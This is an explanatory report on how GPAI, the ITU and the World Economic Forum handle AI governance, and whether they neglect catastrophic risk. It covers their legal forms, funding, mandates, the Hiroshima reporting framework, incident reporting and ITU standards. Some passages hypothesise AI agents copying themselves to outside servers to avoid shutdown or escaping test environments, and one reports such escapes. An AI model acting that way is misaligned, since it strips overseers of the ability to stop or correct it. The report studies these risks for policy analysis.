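# The Global Partnership on AI, the ITU and the World Economic Forum in AI governance, and the charge that they downplay catastrophic risk

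## What are these three bodies, and what would it mean to downplay catastrophic risk?

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Economic Forum (the Forum) bring governments and companies together to discuss how the world should govern artificial intelligence. Critics charge that the three bodies' agendas follow commercial interests and the rivalry between the United States and China, and that the bodies therefore neglect the danger that AI could cause a catastrophe.

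The ITU dates from 1865 and is now the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Much of its work concerns radio frequencies, satellite orbits and technical standards for networks. The Forum, which Klaus Schwab founded in 1971, hosts an annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. GPAI is the only one of the three that deals solely with AI. Fifteen founding members launched it in 2020, and in 2024 it partnered with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. None of the three can order a company to stop training a model.

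### Legal form, money and authority

The ITU and, more loosely, GPAI are international organisations, because governments are the members of both and take the decisions there. The World Economic Forum is a private foundation. It is misleading to call the Forum an international organisation, though people often describe all three bodies that way, and the notes to the accounts in the Forum's *Annual Report 2024–2025* call it "an international organization".

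| | GPAI | ITU | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Partnership of governments, run with the OECD | Intergovernmental organisation with its own treaty; UN agency | Private, non-profit foundation under Swiss law |
| Members | 46 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | States; companies, associations and universities may join in a lesser role | No member states; 973 partners, largely companies |
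| Source of money | Government dues (EUR 20,000 a year for a country that joins) | About 75% from members' contributions, about 25% from charges for services | Mostly partnership and membership fees |
| Who decides | Member governments | Member states, with one vote each | A board of trustees |
| Does anything it issues bind anyone? | No | Yes on telecommunications, but its AI standards are voluntary | No |

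The Forum's status in Switzerland explains some of the confusion. Schwab and the Swiss foreign minister signed an agreement in Davos on 23 January 2015, but the two sides described it differently. The World Economic Forum (2015) announced that it had gained formal status as an "International Institution for Public-Private Cooperation". The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in *Agreement signed with the WEF* (2015), said that the government had recognised the Forum as an "other international body" and that the agreement confirmed its status as a foundation. The department gave easier staff recruitment as an example of what the Forum gained.

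The term "international institution" has legal weight. Under the Swiss Confederation's *Host State Act* (2007), such an institution qualifies for privileges and immunities only if its structures resemble those of an intergovernmental organisation and it performs functions typical of governments or of such organisations. The Swiss government put the Forum in a different category. The Austrian Parliament's *Das Weltwirtschaftsforum* (2026), a briefing for its members, likewise classes the Forum as a private, non-profit Swiss foundation. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) now uses nearly the same words, describing the Forum as an "independent, not-for-profit foundation" whose role is "to facilitate shared understanding". More than half of the Forum's 28 listed trustees hold posts at companies, including both co-chairs, Laurence Fink of the investment firm BlackRock and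 André Hoffmann of the drug maker Roche. The heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the European Central Bank are also trustees.

GPAI has no treaty. A country joins by exchanging letters with the OECD, after the existing members have agreed by consensus to admit it. It must first adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles that is not legally binding. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, the main working body is a Plenary that meets twice a year, approves the work programme and endorses policy papers. Business leaders, trade unions and civil society groups attend as observers, who may speak but have no say in its decisions.

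Of the three bodies, only the ITU can create legal duties, and those duties lie outside AI. The ITU Constitution makes the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations binding on every member state. The ITU says its technical standards, called Recommendations, have "non-mandatory status until they are adopted in national laws", though compliance is high. Companies have more influence over these standards than the voting rules suggest. Only governments may vote at ITU conferences and meetings, according to *International Telecommunication Union*, a guide by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, but the Constitution also entitles fee-paying companies to chair meetings and take part in adopting Recommendations.

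The three bodies' incomes do not track their authority. Each state chooses how much it pays the ITU, in units of CHF 318,000 a year. The ITU's *How we are funded* gives a range from one sixteenth of a unit, about the same as GPAI's dues, to 40 units, or CHF 12.7 million. The ITU based its budget for 2026 and 2027 on just under 356 units, or about CHF 113 million a year from all member states together. The Forum, which cannot bind anyone, took in CHF 468.5 million in the year to June 2025, roughly four times as much. Partnership and membership fees supplied CHF 286.7 million of that.

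### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable global harm, with extinction as the extreme case. No international agreement sets the death toll at which a harm becomes catastrophic, but scale and permanence separate these outcomes from other serious damage. In July 2026, a scientific panel that advises the UN on AI presented its first report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the panel documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe mental health harms. People are suffering those harms now, and they deserve attention from any body that works on AI, but they are not catastrophic in this sense. A body could work hard on them while ignoring catastrophic risk.

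Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026. Governments do not always disclose which models they count as frontier. In June 2026 the US president signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for government access to "covered frontier models" before release. Tanner and colleagues report that the process for deciding which models qualify is classified. Discussions of catastrophic risk focus on frontier models because dangerous new abilities are likely to appear there first.

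A catastrophe could happen in several ways, including through misuse. A small group with little training might get step-by-step help from an AI model in making a virus more contagious, and so start a pandemic that none of its members could have started alone.

Another route is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Suppose a company puts an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) in charge of its computing centres. The agent copies itself to rented servers in several countries because a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. By the time the staff notice, nobody can find and switch off every copy. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. This finding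 describes a widening gap but does not show how close a loss of control is.

AI could escalate a crisis into war even without a malicious user or an uncontrollable system. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system made that judgement instead and recommended a launch within minutes, and the other side relied on a similar system to respond, the two governments could end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted.

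The routes call for different remedies. Limits on who can use a model help against misuse, while tests before release and reliable shutdown methods help against loss of control. Escalation is mainly a matter for agreements between armed forces. A body may therefore address one route seriously without addressing the others.

At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, governments warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes that warning alongside the same declaration's reference to AI's "enormous global opportunities". He argues that texts agreed between governments routinely pair the promise of AI with its dangers. If he is right, governments may include warnings of grave danger as much from diplomatic habit as because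 they consider the danger a priority, and their mentions of opportunity are poor evidence that they are indifferent to it.

### Four tests of downplaying

A body can downplay a risk by denying it, ranking it low, leaving it out of its work programme, or naming it and then doing nothing about it. Each of these requires different evidence to establish.

Denial is the most serious accusation and the easiest to check. It holds only if the body or its leaders have said that catastrophic risk is unreal or not worth considering. Silence doesn't count as denial, and neither does a dismissive remark by a guest on a panel. The Forum, for example, attaches a note to its articles attributing the views to their authors alone.

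Whether a body ranks catastrophic risk low depends on what else is on its list. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. This matters for GPAI and the ITU, where governments decide, but it is weak evidence that governments downplay catastrophe. "Safety" in such a consultation covers far more than catastrophic risk, and a subject that comes second or third on a long list has not been ranked low. A low rank can also reflect an honest belief that catastrophe is unlikely, which is different from indifference and may not be a fault.

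What a body leaves out of its work programme depends partly on its purpose. The purposes in the ITU Constitution all concern telecommunications, so the absence of a project on engineered viruses may only reflect a sensible division of labour with other agencies. The World Economic Forum cannot explain an omission this way, because it chooses its own subjects and says that it concentrates on "the most critical global issues". GPAI's member governments approve its programme through their Plenary, so they are responsible for what it omits.

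The charge of naming catastrophic risk without acting on it is harder to judge, because these bodies cannot make binding rules on AI. It is fair to expect them to act within their powers, and to do more than issue another declaration. GPAI could publish methods for testing dangerous abilities, the ITU could write a standard, and the Forum could press its partner companies for a commitment and then report which of them kept it.

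It also matters whether the body has named the risk at all. In February 2026 the ministers who chaired GPAI's Council described its core mission as championing AI that is, among other things, "safe, secure and trustworthy" (OECD, *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs*, 2026). Those words could refer to a pandemic or to a faulty medical device, but they don't name catastrophic risk from AI. The ITU Constitution's phrase "the safety of life" doesn't name it either, and appears in connection with the cooperation of telecommunication services.

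A body can downplay a risk by one test and not by another. Suppose the ministers of an invented Meridian Council of thirty governments declare that losing control of AI is among the gravest dangers of the century. They have acknowledged the risk and ranked it high. The Council then adopts a two-year work programme of twelve projects on subjects such as farming, teacher training and data centres, with none on loss of control, so it fails the test of including the risk in its work. After complaints, the ministers add a working group on loss of control but give it no staff, budget or deadline, and it meets once. The Council now names the risk in its programme without acting on it. A defender who quotes the declaration and a critic who points to the single meeting would both have their facts right.

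### Two groups of critics

Safety critics fault the three bodies for neglecting catastrophic risk, while accountability critics fault them for serving companies and states and neglecting rights, affected people and present harms. The two groups often want different things, even when they object to the same meeting. In June 2026, for example, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. A safety critic might welcome the invitation, because these firms build the models that could cause a catastrophe, and complain only if nobody at the lunch discussed that risk. An accountability critic might object to inviting the companies at all, because they should not help write the rules that will govern them. Some accountability critics also regard talk of extinction as a distraction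 from harms that people already suffer.

For this reason, proving one complaint does not prove the other. Evidence that companies influence a body would support the accountability critics, but it would not show that the body neglects catastrophic risk, since some companies that build frontier AI warn of that risk themselves.

Both complaints concern agenda-setting, which means deciding what questions a body discusses. Natorski, who studied public documents and attended international AI meetings up to mid-2025, concludes that states still have the decisive say in setting agendas, even where companies and civil society take part. His subject is cooperation between states, so the finding is relevant to GPAI and the ITU. It does not show who sets the agenda at the Forum, where trustees govern and no state has a vote.

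## What does the Global Partnership on AI do, and how has its mandate changed?

GPAI produces policy research, databases and reporting schemes on AI, and brings ministers and experts together to discuss them. Since July 2024 it has in effect been the OECD's AI programme, opened to a few countries outside the OECD. Its founders had set out to build a scientific panel that would give governments a common account of the evidence.

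### From panel to partnership

On 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Canada, Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and French president Emmanuel Macron announced a plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body in which scientists assess published research on global warming and governments approve the summaries line by line. The climate panel doesn't tell governments what to do, but having approved its findings makes it hard for them to deny those findings later.

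The mandate that Canada and France announced that December was looser. Under the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the AI panel would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members", share best practices and convene other initiatives. Its mission was to guide the "responsible adoption of AI", which assumes that countries will adopt it. The mandate suggested eight themes, such as privacy, the future of work and equity, but none of them named misuse or loss of control. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft of the founding text, followed in May. It listed ten shared values, including human rights, economic growth and the free market, and called for a review within three years of the launch. These texts allowed the panel to study catastrophic risk if its members asked, but did not require it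 to.

On 15 June 2020, Canada, France, twelve other countries and the EU launched GPAI instead of that panel. It aimed to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy" through projects that a government or company could use. Governments lost the prospect of a single reference point for the science. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and the UN's own scientific panel have since taken on that job. The founders gained a body that could test ideas in practice and that the United States was willing to join, partly as a counterweight to China.

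It is hard to establish why the plan shrank. In the launch announcement, which the French chamber of commerce in Singapore published as *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the founders described GPAI as the culmination of two years' work on the 2018 plan, not as a retreat from it. Four years later, Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024) called the original plan "hyper-ambitious" and recalled weak American support and little Chinese involvement. This journalist's summary doesn't show that American reluctance caused the change, but it fits the outcome, since a panel meant to be the authority on AI would have had little standing without the United States and China, which build most of the technology.

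### Working groups and early outputs

GPAI started with four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Their members came from companies, universities, civil society and governments. The OECD hosted a small secretariat in Paris, and centres of expertise in Montréal and Paris, later joined by one in Tokyo, supported the experts. Canada, France and Japan each pay for their own centre and decide its role, so these three governments have more influence over practical projects than the other members.

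Bengio co-chaired the responsible AI group. According to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, supporters hoped his presence would give the new body immediate credibility. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, served as a US representative to GPAI and co-chaired a separate OECD expert group on AI futures. Both men are among the best-known scientists to warn that AI could escape human control, so GPAI had access to people who could have explained that danger.

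The responsible AI group spent much of its effort on other problems. In 2021 one of its projects proposed a way to test whether social media recommendation algorithms push users towards violent extremist content. Outside researchers cannot run such experiments alone, so they would work with the companies, using the companies' own methods for testing changes to their platforms.

The same project produced a bolder proposal in 2023, with Bengio and Russell among its twelve authors. Under it, a company could release a generative model to the public only if it also supplied a reliable tool for detecting the model's output. Anyone could submit a text or an image, and the tool would report whether all or part of it came from that model. A developer could build such a tool by hiding a statistical watermark in the output, or by logging everything the model generates and searching the log for a match.

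Under the detection proposal, a developer that could not provide a detection tool would have to hold its model back, though GPAI could only recommend this condition. Many proposals for preventing catastrophe also set a condition for release, but require a dangerous-capability test instead of a detection tool. The detection proposal addressed deception, such as fake news or a student's ghostwritten essay. A detector would not stop a model from helping someone make a virus.

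### The merger with the OECD

The expiry of its hosting agreement led GPAI to merge with the OECD's AI work. The OECD had hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ended in December 2023, and the members failed to negotiate a new one in time. The concept note that GPAI (2024) circulated to its members records this failure but doesn't give the cause. The members obtained a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, and set up a working group, which proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD's AI work. GPAI's Executive Council chose the second on 7 March. The final text went to ministers on 26 June with a deadline of 28 June, and silence counted as approval. India, which held the chair, announced the result in New Delhi the following week.

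The official reasons were cost and duplication. Two secretariats in the same organisation had been serving overlapping groups of countries and experts. Under the new arrangement, OECD members pay through the OECD's core budget, and other countries pay EUR 20,000 instead of EUR 54,000.

GPAI gave up its institutional independence. It now works under the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's. Science|Business concluded that GPAI had become "just another programme at the OECD", though an unusual one, because countries outside the OECD help run it. The OECD's members gave up exclusive control of their AI programme. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore gained an equal say in the programme of work and in decisions on new members. The OECD also agreed to publish the joint work under GPAI's name.

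Most of what GPAI now does on safety came from the OECD. When they merged, GPAI still had the same four expert groups as in 2020, while the OECD had six, including those on AI incidents, AI futures, and risk and accountability. Because the two now share a name, it is easy to credit GPAI with work that the OECD had begun earlier, or to blame it for gaps in that work.

| Activity | Who began it | GPAI's part now |
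|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | OECD, 2019 | Countries must adhere to them to join |
| Online observatory of national AI policies | OECD, 2020 | Main channel for GPAI's data and publications |
| Groups on responsible AI, data governance, work and innovation | GPAI, 2020 | Merged into one expert community |
| Groups on incidents, AI futures, and risk and accountability | OECD, before the merger | Merged into the same community |
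| Common format for reporting AI incidents | OECD expert group, set up in 2023 | GPAI approved it in December 2024 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | OECD, at the G7's request | Ministers count improving it among their key projects |

### How decisions are made now

Ministers meet in the Council to set the general direction, and a small Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions between Plenary meetings. Companies, trade unions and civil society groups also sit on the Steering Group and can propose projects there, but the Steering Group cannot approve anything.

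To produce a GPAI report, the OECD's staff draft an outline with the relevant experts and send it for comment to the Steering Group, then to the Plenary. They write the full text with the experts' help, and the Plenary decides whether to approve and declassify it. Because the Plenary works by consensus, a single government can hold up a report. A strong GPAI statement on catastrophic risk would need the agreement of every member, including the United States and India, regardless of the experts' views.

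GPAI's concept note allows experts to carry out projects outside the official programme and publish them under a related brand with a different logo. Members get three weeks to comment on each proposal, and the partnership contributes no money. The note does not specify whether a government's objection would stop a project. More than 500 experts now belong to the community, most of them from outside government. Member governments nominate them or OECD staff invite them.

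GPAI had 44 member countries at the merger. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, and the OECD's current list shows no later change. One purpose of the merger was to bring in poorer countries. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told Science|Business in 2024 that Africa was "a focus" for new members, but Senegal is still the only African member, and both countries that have joined since the merger are rich. Applicants must show that they play a proactive role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Accountability critics could fairly ask how the members applied that condition to Saudi Arabia.

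After its February 2026 Council meeting, GPAI (2026) listed key projects that included live data on computing capacity and investment, an AI Policy Toolkit for countries around the world, and a study of AI in agriculture. Ministers also wanted continued analysis of AI agents, more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue, and wider participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework. Most of this work helps governments adopt AI and make policy for it, but under the Hiroshima framework, the companies that build AI are asked to account for what they do.

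### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

The framework takes its name from the 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima, where leaders began a process that led to a code of conduct for AI developers. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" on 11 actions, from testing for risks to labelling AI-generated content. The risks it names include models that copy themselves and models that make biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, as Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* noted at the time. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the reporting framework in February 2025.

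Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is based in an OECD or GPAI country, or in another country that adheres to the OECD's AI Principles. China is in none of these groups, so Chinese developers cannot take part. The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions on seven themes, including how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and invests in safety research. Organisations declare that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

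According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links before they publish its answers. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the safeguards adequate.

A company that never reports faces no penalty. One that has reported must do so again at least every 12 months, or the OECD may remove it from a web page that displays participants' names and logos. The OECD may also remove a company that ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts against its own report. The staff do not check the substance of reports, so they would usually learn of a false answer only from a journalist, an employee or a rival. A company that is removed loses some prestige, but the framework does not provide for fines.

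By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, since 16 of the first year's participants reported again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each reported twice. Neither Meta nor Elon Musk's company xAI appears by name. Amazon's only report dates from October 2025 and the only one from SoftBank, a Japanese investor, dates from April 2025, so both are past the 12-month limit. The OECD still lists them, but the list is also an archive, so this doesn't prove that the OECD has waived the limit.

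The reports are uneven. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most described practices in general terms and did not make clear which were in place and which were only planned. Companies wrote about safety evaluations but seldom gave error rates or other results. This was partly because many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how. Bogen and colleagues also found that some developers of the most capable models relied on documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice, although they had the resources to say more.

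For catastrophic risk, those developers' answers matter most. In the first 20 reports, developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they would add safeguards, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. A few organisations were exploring security concerns about artificial general intelligence. The reports therefore show which companies have thresholds, but not whether the thresholds are sensible or whether the companies have kept to them. Participants also objected strongly to any ranking of their reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. They may be right, but the lack of a ranking also benefits companies with weak safeguards.

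The OECD revised the framework in May 2026. Version 2.0 combines tick-box answers with free text, which makes reports easier to compare, and separates the questions for companies that build models from those for companies that use them. It also covers AI agents. The OECD (2026) said the main purpose was to draw in small and medium-sized firms, and that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. One of them, the French model developer Mistral AI, had not appeared on the list of reports by 19 November.

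The revision has widened participation. Organisations reporting in 2026 include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Their reports may help similar organisations use AI well, but they add nothing to what the public knows about frontier models, and a rising number of reports is a poor measure of progress on catastrophic risk. The revision did not change verification.

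Companies that operate in Europe already face firmer obligations. CeSIA, a French safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that EU requirements cover the subject of 80% of the questions, and that 58% of these, or a little under half of all the questions, overlap strongly or partly in content. The Hiroshima reports differ in being public and voluntary, so they can show outsiders what a company would otherwise tell only a regulator, if the company chooses to include it.

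### Recording AI incidents

The Hiroshima reports cover what companies say they do to prevent harm, while the OECD's work on incidents, which also began before the merger, covers cases in which something went wrong. An expert group that the OECD set up in January 2023 first had to agree on definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human or legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. The second definition matters for catastrophic risk because it would be too dangerous to wait for a first full-scale catastrophe to learn from.

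The group then designed a common form for reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains how the designers collected 88 possible items from four existing databases and classification schemes and cut them to 29. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, the identity of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The optional items include the number of deaths and how much autonomy the system had. People from the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, which both work on catastrophic risk, contributed to the form, as did staff of IBM and Microsoft. GPAI approved the form on 13 December 2024.

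Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a company's test environment and copies itself to an outside server, and engineers delete the copy an hour later. An employee could enter the agent as the direct cause, attach the server logs and state their affiliation with the developer. The severity scale runs from "hazard" through "serious incident" to "disaster", and this case would probably count as a serious hazard because nobody was harmed. The employee could use the optional items to record that the agent acted without human supervision and to describe what the company did to stop it. A regulator in another country could then search for similar cases.

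That employee has no duty to fill in the form, though. Governments may adopt it, and each decides whether reporting is compulsory, who must report and which authority receives the reports. Where no national law requires a report, a company that doesn't file one faces no penalty from GPAI or the OECD. Perset and colleagues also planned to let anyone submit reports to the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, an online database that had until then drawn its cases from news coverage.

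The monitor relies on the news, which leaves a serious gap. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* links to the monitor's October 2026 entry on AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that escaped their testing environments. The monitor could record those escapes because they had become public. Near misses that laboratories keep to themselves never reach the database, and the early signs of a loss of control are likely to appear inside laboratories first.

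At a meeting on AI safety in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most important safety infrastructure to build for frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He suggested that GPAI's common form could eventually lead to an international centre for responding to AI incidents. GPAI's ministers met in the same city that day but did not list such a centre among their key projects.

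## What does the ITU do on AI, and where does its authority end?

The ITU writes technical standards for AI, trains people to use it, runs the AI for Good summits in Geneva and helps staff the UN's new talks on AI governance. Its member governments have authorised this work mainly where it concerns telecommunications, and have given the ITU no power over the companies that build frontier AI.

### The mandate from Bucharest

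The ITU's work on AI is based on Resolution 214, which its highest authority, the Plenipotentiary Conference, adopted in Bucharest in 2022. The conference meets every four years, and all member states may attend. The resolution, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), confines the ITU to its "mandate and core competencies". It gives the ITU the tasks of continuing its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and fostering the networks that people need to deploy AI.

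The resolution therefore covers both the use of AI in telecommunications and the use of telecommunications to support AI. Its mandate would include a phone company using AI to predict which of its masts will be overloaded, and a rural clinic that needs a better connection before it can use a diagnostic model. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus more contagious has no obvious connection with either kind of work.

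The limits in Resolution 214 are looser than they look, because almost every AI service runs over a network. The resolution also instructs the secretary-general to work with other UN agencies on uses of AI that support sustainable development, which allows for projects on farming, health and schools. *International Telecommunication Union's Contribution to the priority theme*, a submission to a UN commission, describes the ITU's work under the resolution as "an ambitious programme on AI". A government that wanted the ITU to study the security of AI agents could also make a reasonable case under the resolution.

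The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the resolution. The closest wording is that AI in telecommunications "brings both opportunities and challenges". The resolution also lists other organisations that already develop AI principles and standards, including UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency), the OECD and GPAI. The governments in Bucharest may have left the larger dangers to those bodies, or may not have had such dangers in mind. The conference ended on 14 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

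Some of those who shaped the resolution wanted it narrow. It grew partly out of a draft by Canada and the United States, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), and partly out of a European one. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB), which represents American companies, had been wary of letting the ITU take on AI because badly drawn policies "could stifle innovation". It supported a resolution about making networks more efficient, and the final text largely fits that description. But the governments that drafted the text had their own reasons to limit the ITU to telecommunications, so this doesn't prove that the companies' lobbying produced it.

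### What governments decided in Doha

Resolution 214 came up for revision at the next Plenipotentiary Conference, in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Governments submitted six proposals to change it. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an opinion article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes five of them as modest. These five came from the African Telecommunication Union, Australia, the Arab states, CEPT (through which EU member states and their neighbours coordinate their positions on telecommunications), and China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

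The sixth came from the United States and, according to Rutkowski's article, would have removed the resolution's references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The ITU posted the document on 25 October, 15 days before the conference opened, on its page for the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). The United States had helped to write the resolution four years earlier.

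The American draft would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which in writing about catastrophic risk usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The rest of the proposal suggests that the change was not a sign of concern about that risk, since the proposal would have stopped the ITU from helping governments decide what to do about such systems.

Read plainly, such a ban would have threatened the ITU's courses on AI governance, its guides for regulators and its help with national AI strategies. It might also have conflicted with the ITU's role in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which comes from the UN General Assembly rather than the ITU's own members. Still, a telecommunications agency has little expertise in the ethics or regulation of frontier models, so a government could reasonably prefer that it concentrate on networks and leave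 the rest to other bodies. Safety critics would want to know which bodies the United States had in mind.

It is unclear whether governments accepted any part of the American proposal, because no adopted text of a revised Resolution 214 is publicly available yet. Representatives of 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended the conference, and 158 signed the Final Acts, its collected decisions. According to CircleID's news report *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the ITU posted a provisional version on 27 November but restricted it to authorised users.

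Summaries of the outcome are encouraging but not very precise. Governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI, according to *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026). CircleID lists among the priorities AI standards for security and interoperability (the ability of systems from different makers to work together) and technical training in developing countries. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the member states set these priorities by consensus.

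None of this shows which side won, because governments could have expanded work on standards and training whether they accepted or rejected a ban on governance and ethics. "Security" in an AI standard might mean protection against stolen passwords, or also against agents that act against their operators' wishes. The Doha conference is therefore good evidence that governments want the ITU to do more on AI, but almost no evidence about whether they want it to address catastrophic risk.

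AI was also only one of many items on the agenda. Delegates dealt with submarine cables, disaster communications and the roughly two billion people who remain offline, and they adopted the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) notes that the conference set the mandate and work agenda through 2030. Between conferences, a Council of 48 states controls the money and oversees the secretariat's work, but it cannot rewrite a resolution of the full membership. If the Doha text barely covers frontier AI, the next regular opportunity to change it is four years away.

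### The current programme

By the time of the Doha conference, the ITU's AI programme had grown well beyond running networks more efficiently. In 2025 the secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ordered a review that found more than 100 AI activities across the organisation. Staff judged each one on criteria such as priority, funding and potential to grow, and considered whether to expand, maintain or close it. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which Bogdan-Martin submitted to the Council in March, sorts the results into three pillars.

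The first pillar, "solutions and knowledge", covers AI for Good and practical projects. One project maps where people live beyond the reach of mobile phone alerts, so governments can see who would miss a flood warning. The map covers 33 countries, and the ITU is training regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to run it themselves. Another project, with the engineering association IEEE, supports generative AI tools for public services in the Gambia, Lesotho and Bangladesh.

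The second pillar, "Skills and capacity", consists mostly of training. The ITU plans to work with Google's philanthropic arm and another foundation on school clubs in five African countries, which will teach AI and robotics to pupils aged 10 to 18. A Japanese-funded project in Asia and the Pacific trained 253 people from 16 countries in 2025. In October 2025, the ITU also launched a course called "AI governance in practice", with participants from 33 countries. They study ethics, cybersecurity and law, and draft five-year plans for governing AI in their own countries. This sort of course would have been the hardest to defend under the American proposal.

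The third pillar is "standards and policy". The report counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including documents still in development. Many deal directly with telecommunications, such as those on methods for predicting call quality. Others cover robots or the environmental impact of AI. The ITU has also worked with other standards bodies on two papers about detecting deepfakes.

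The standards on AI agents are the part of this work most closely related to losing control of AI. The ITU's security experts are drafting standards on threats to agents, frameworks for deciding which agents to trust, and identity management, which lets a computer system check which agent it is dealing with. Suppose an agent tries to rent a server. A common identity system could show the hosting company who operates the agent and whether the operator has authorised the rental. This would make it easier to trace a malfunctioning agent and harder for it to act without anyone's knowledge. It would help less if the agent stole a human customer's credentials, and it would not help at all if the hosting company ignored the standard.

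An academic advisory group at the ITU is also writing a report on topics including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work). The March report describes no project to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and none dedicated to loss of control. That omission counts against the ITU, although its telecommunications mandate is a partial excuse.

Bogdan-Martin asked the Council for more funding to sustain and expand the AI programme. Her report gives no sum and refers to a separate budget document for the request. She argues that resources must "keep pace" with AI for Good, the standards work and the UN dialogue. If the Council agrees, the ITU will probably expand its existing activities, because that is what the secretariat has proposed.

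### How the ITU makes a standard

The third pillar, technical standards, has the most influence outside Geneva because companies build products around them. The ITU's standards arm develops them in study groups, each responsible for a field such as security or multimedia. Resolution 101 (ITU, 2024) gave these groups their own AI mandate, which the resolution's title limits to AI "in support of" telecommunications and ICTs.

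A standard starts with a contribution, a written proposal from a member. Members include governments and more than 1,000 businesses, universities, civil society groups and other organisations. If the study group takes up the proposal, it appoints an editor, often a company engineer, who revises the draft as other members send comments and rival texts. This can take a few meetings or several years. Members who can afford to send engineers to every meeting have an advantage, and Chinese companies have been especially active.

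When the draft is ready, the study group chooses between two routes to approval.

| | Alternative approval process | Traditional approval process |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Most technical standards | Standards with policy or regulatory implications |
| Consultation | A four-week "last call" for comments from governments and other members | At least three months, with governments |
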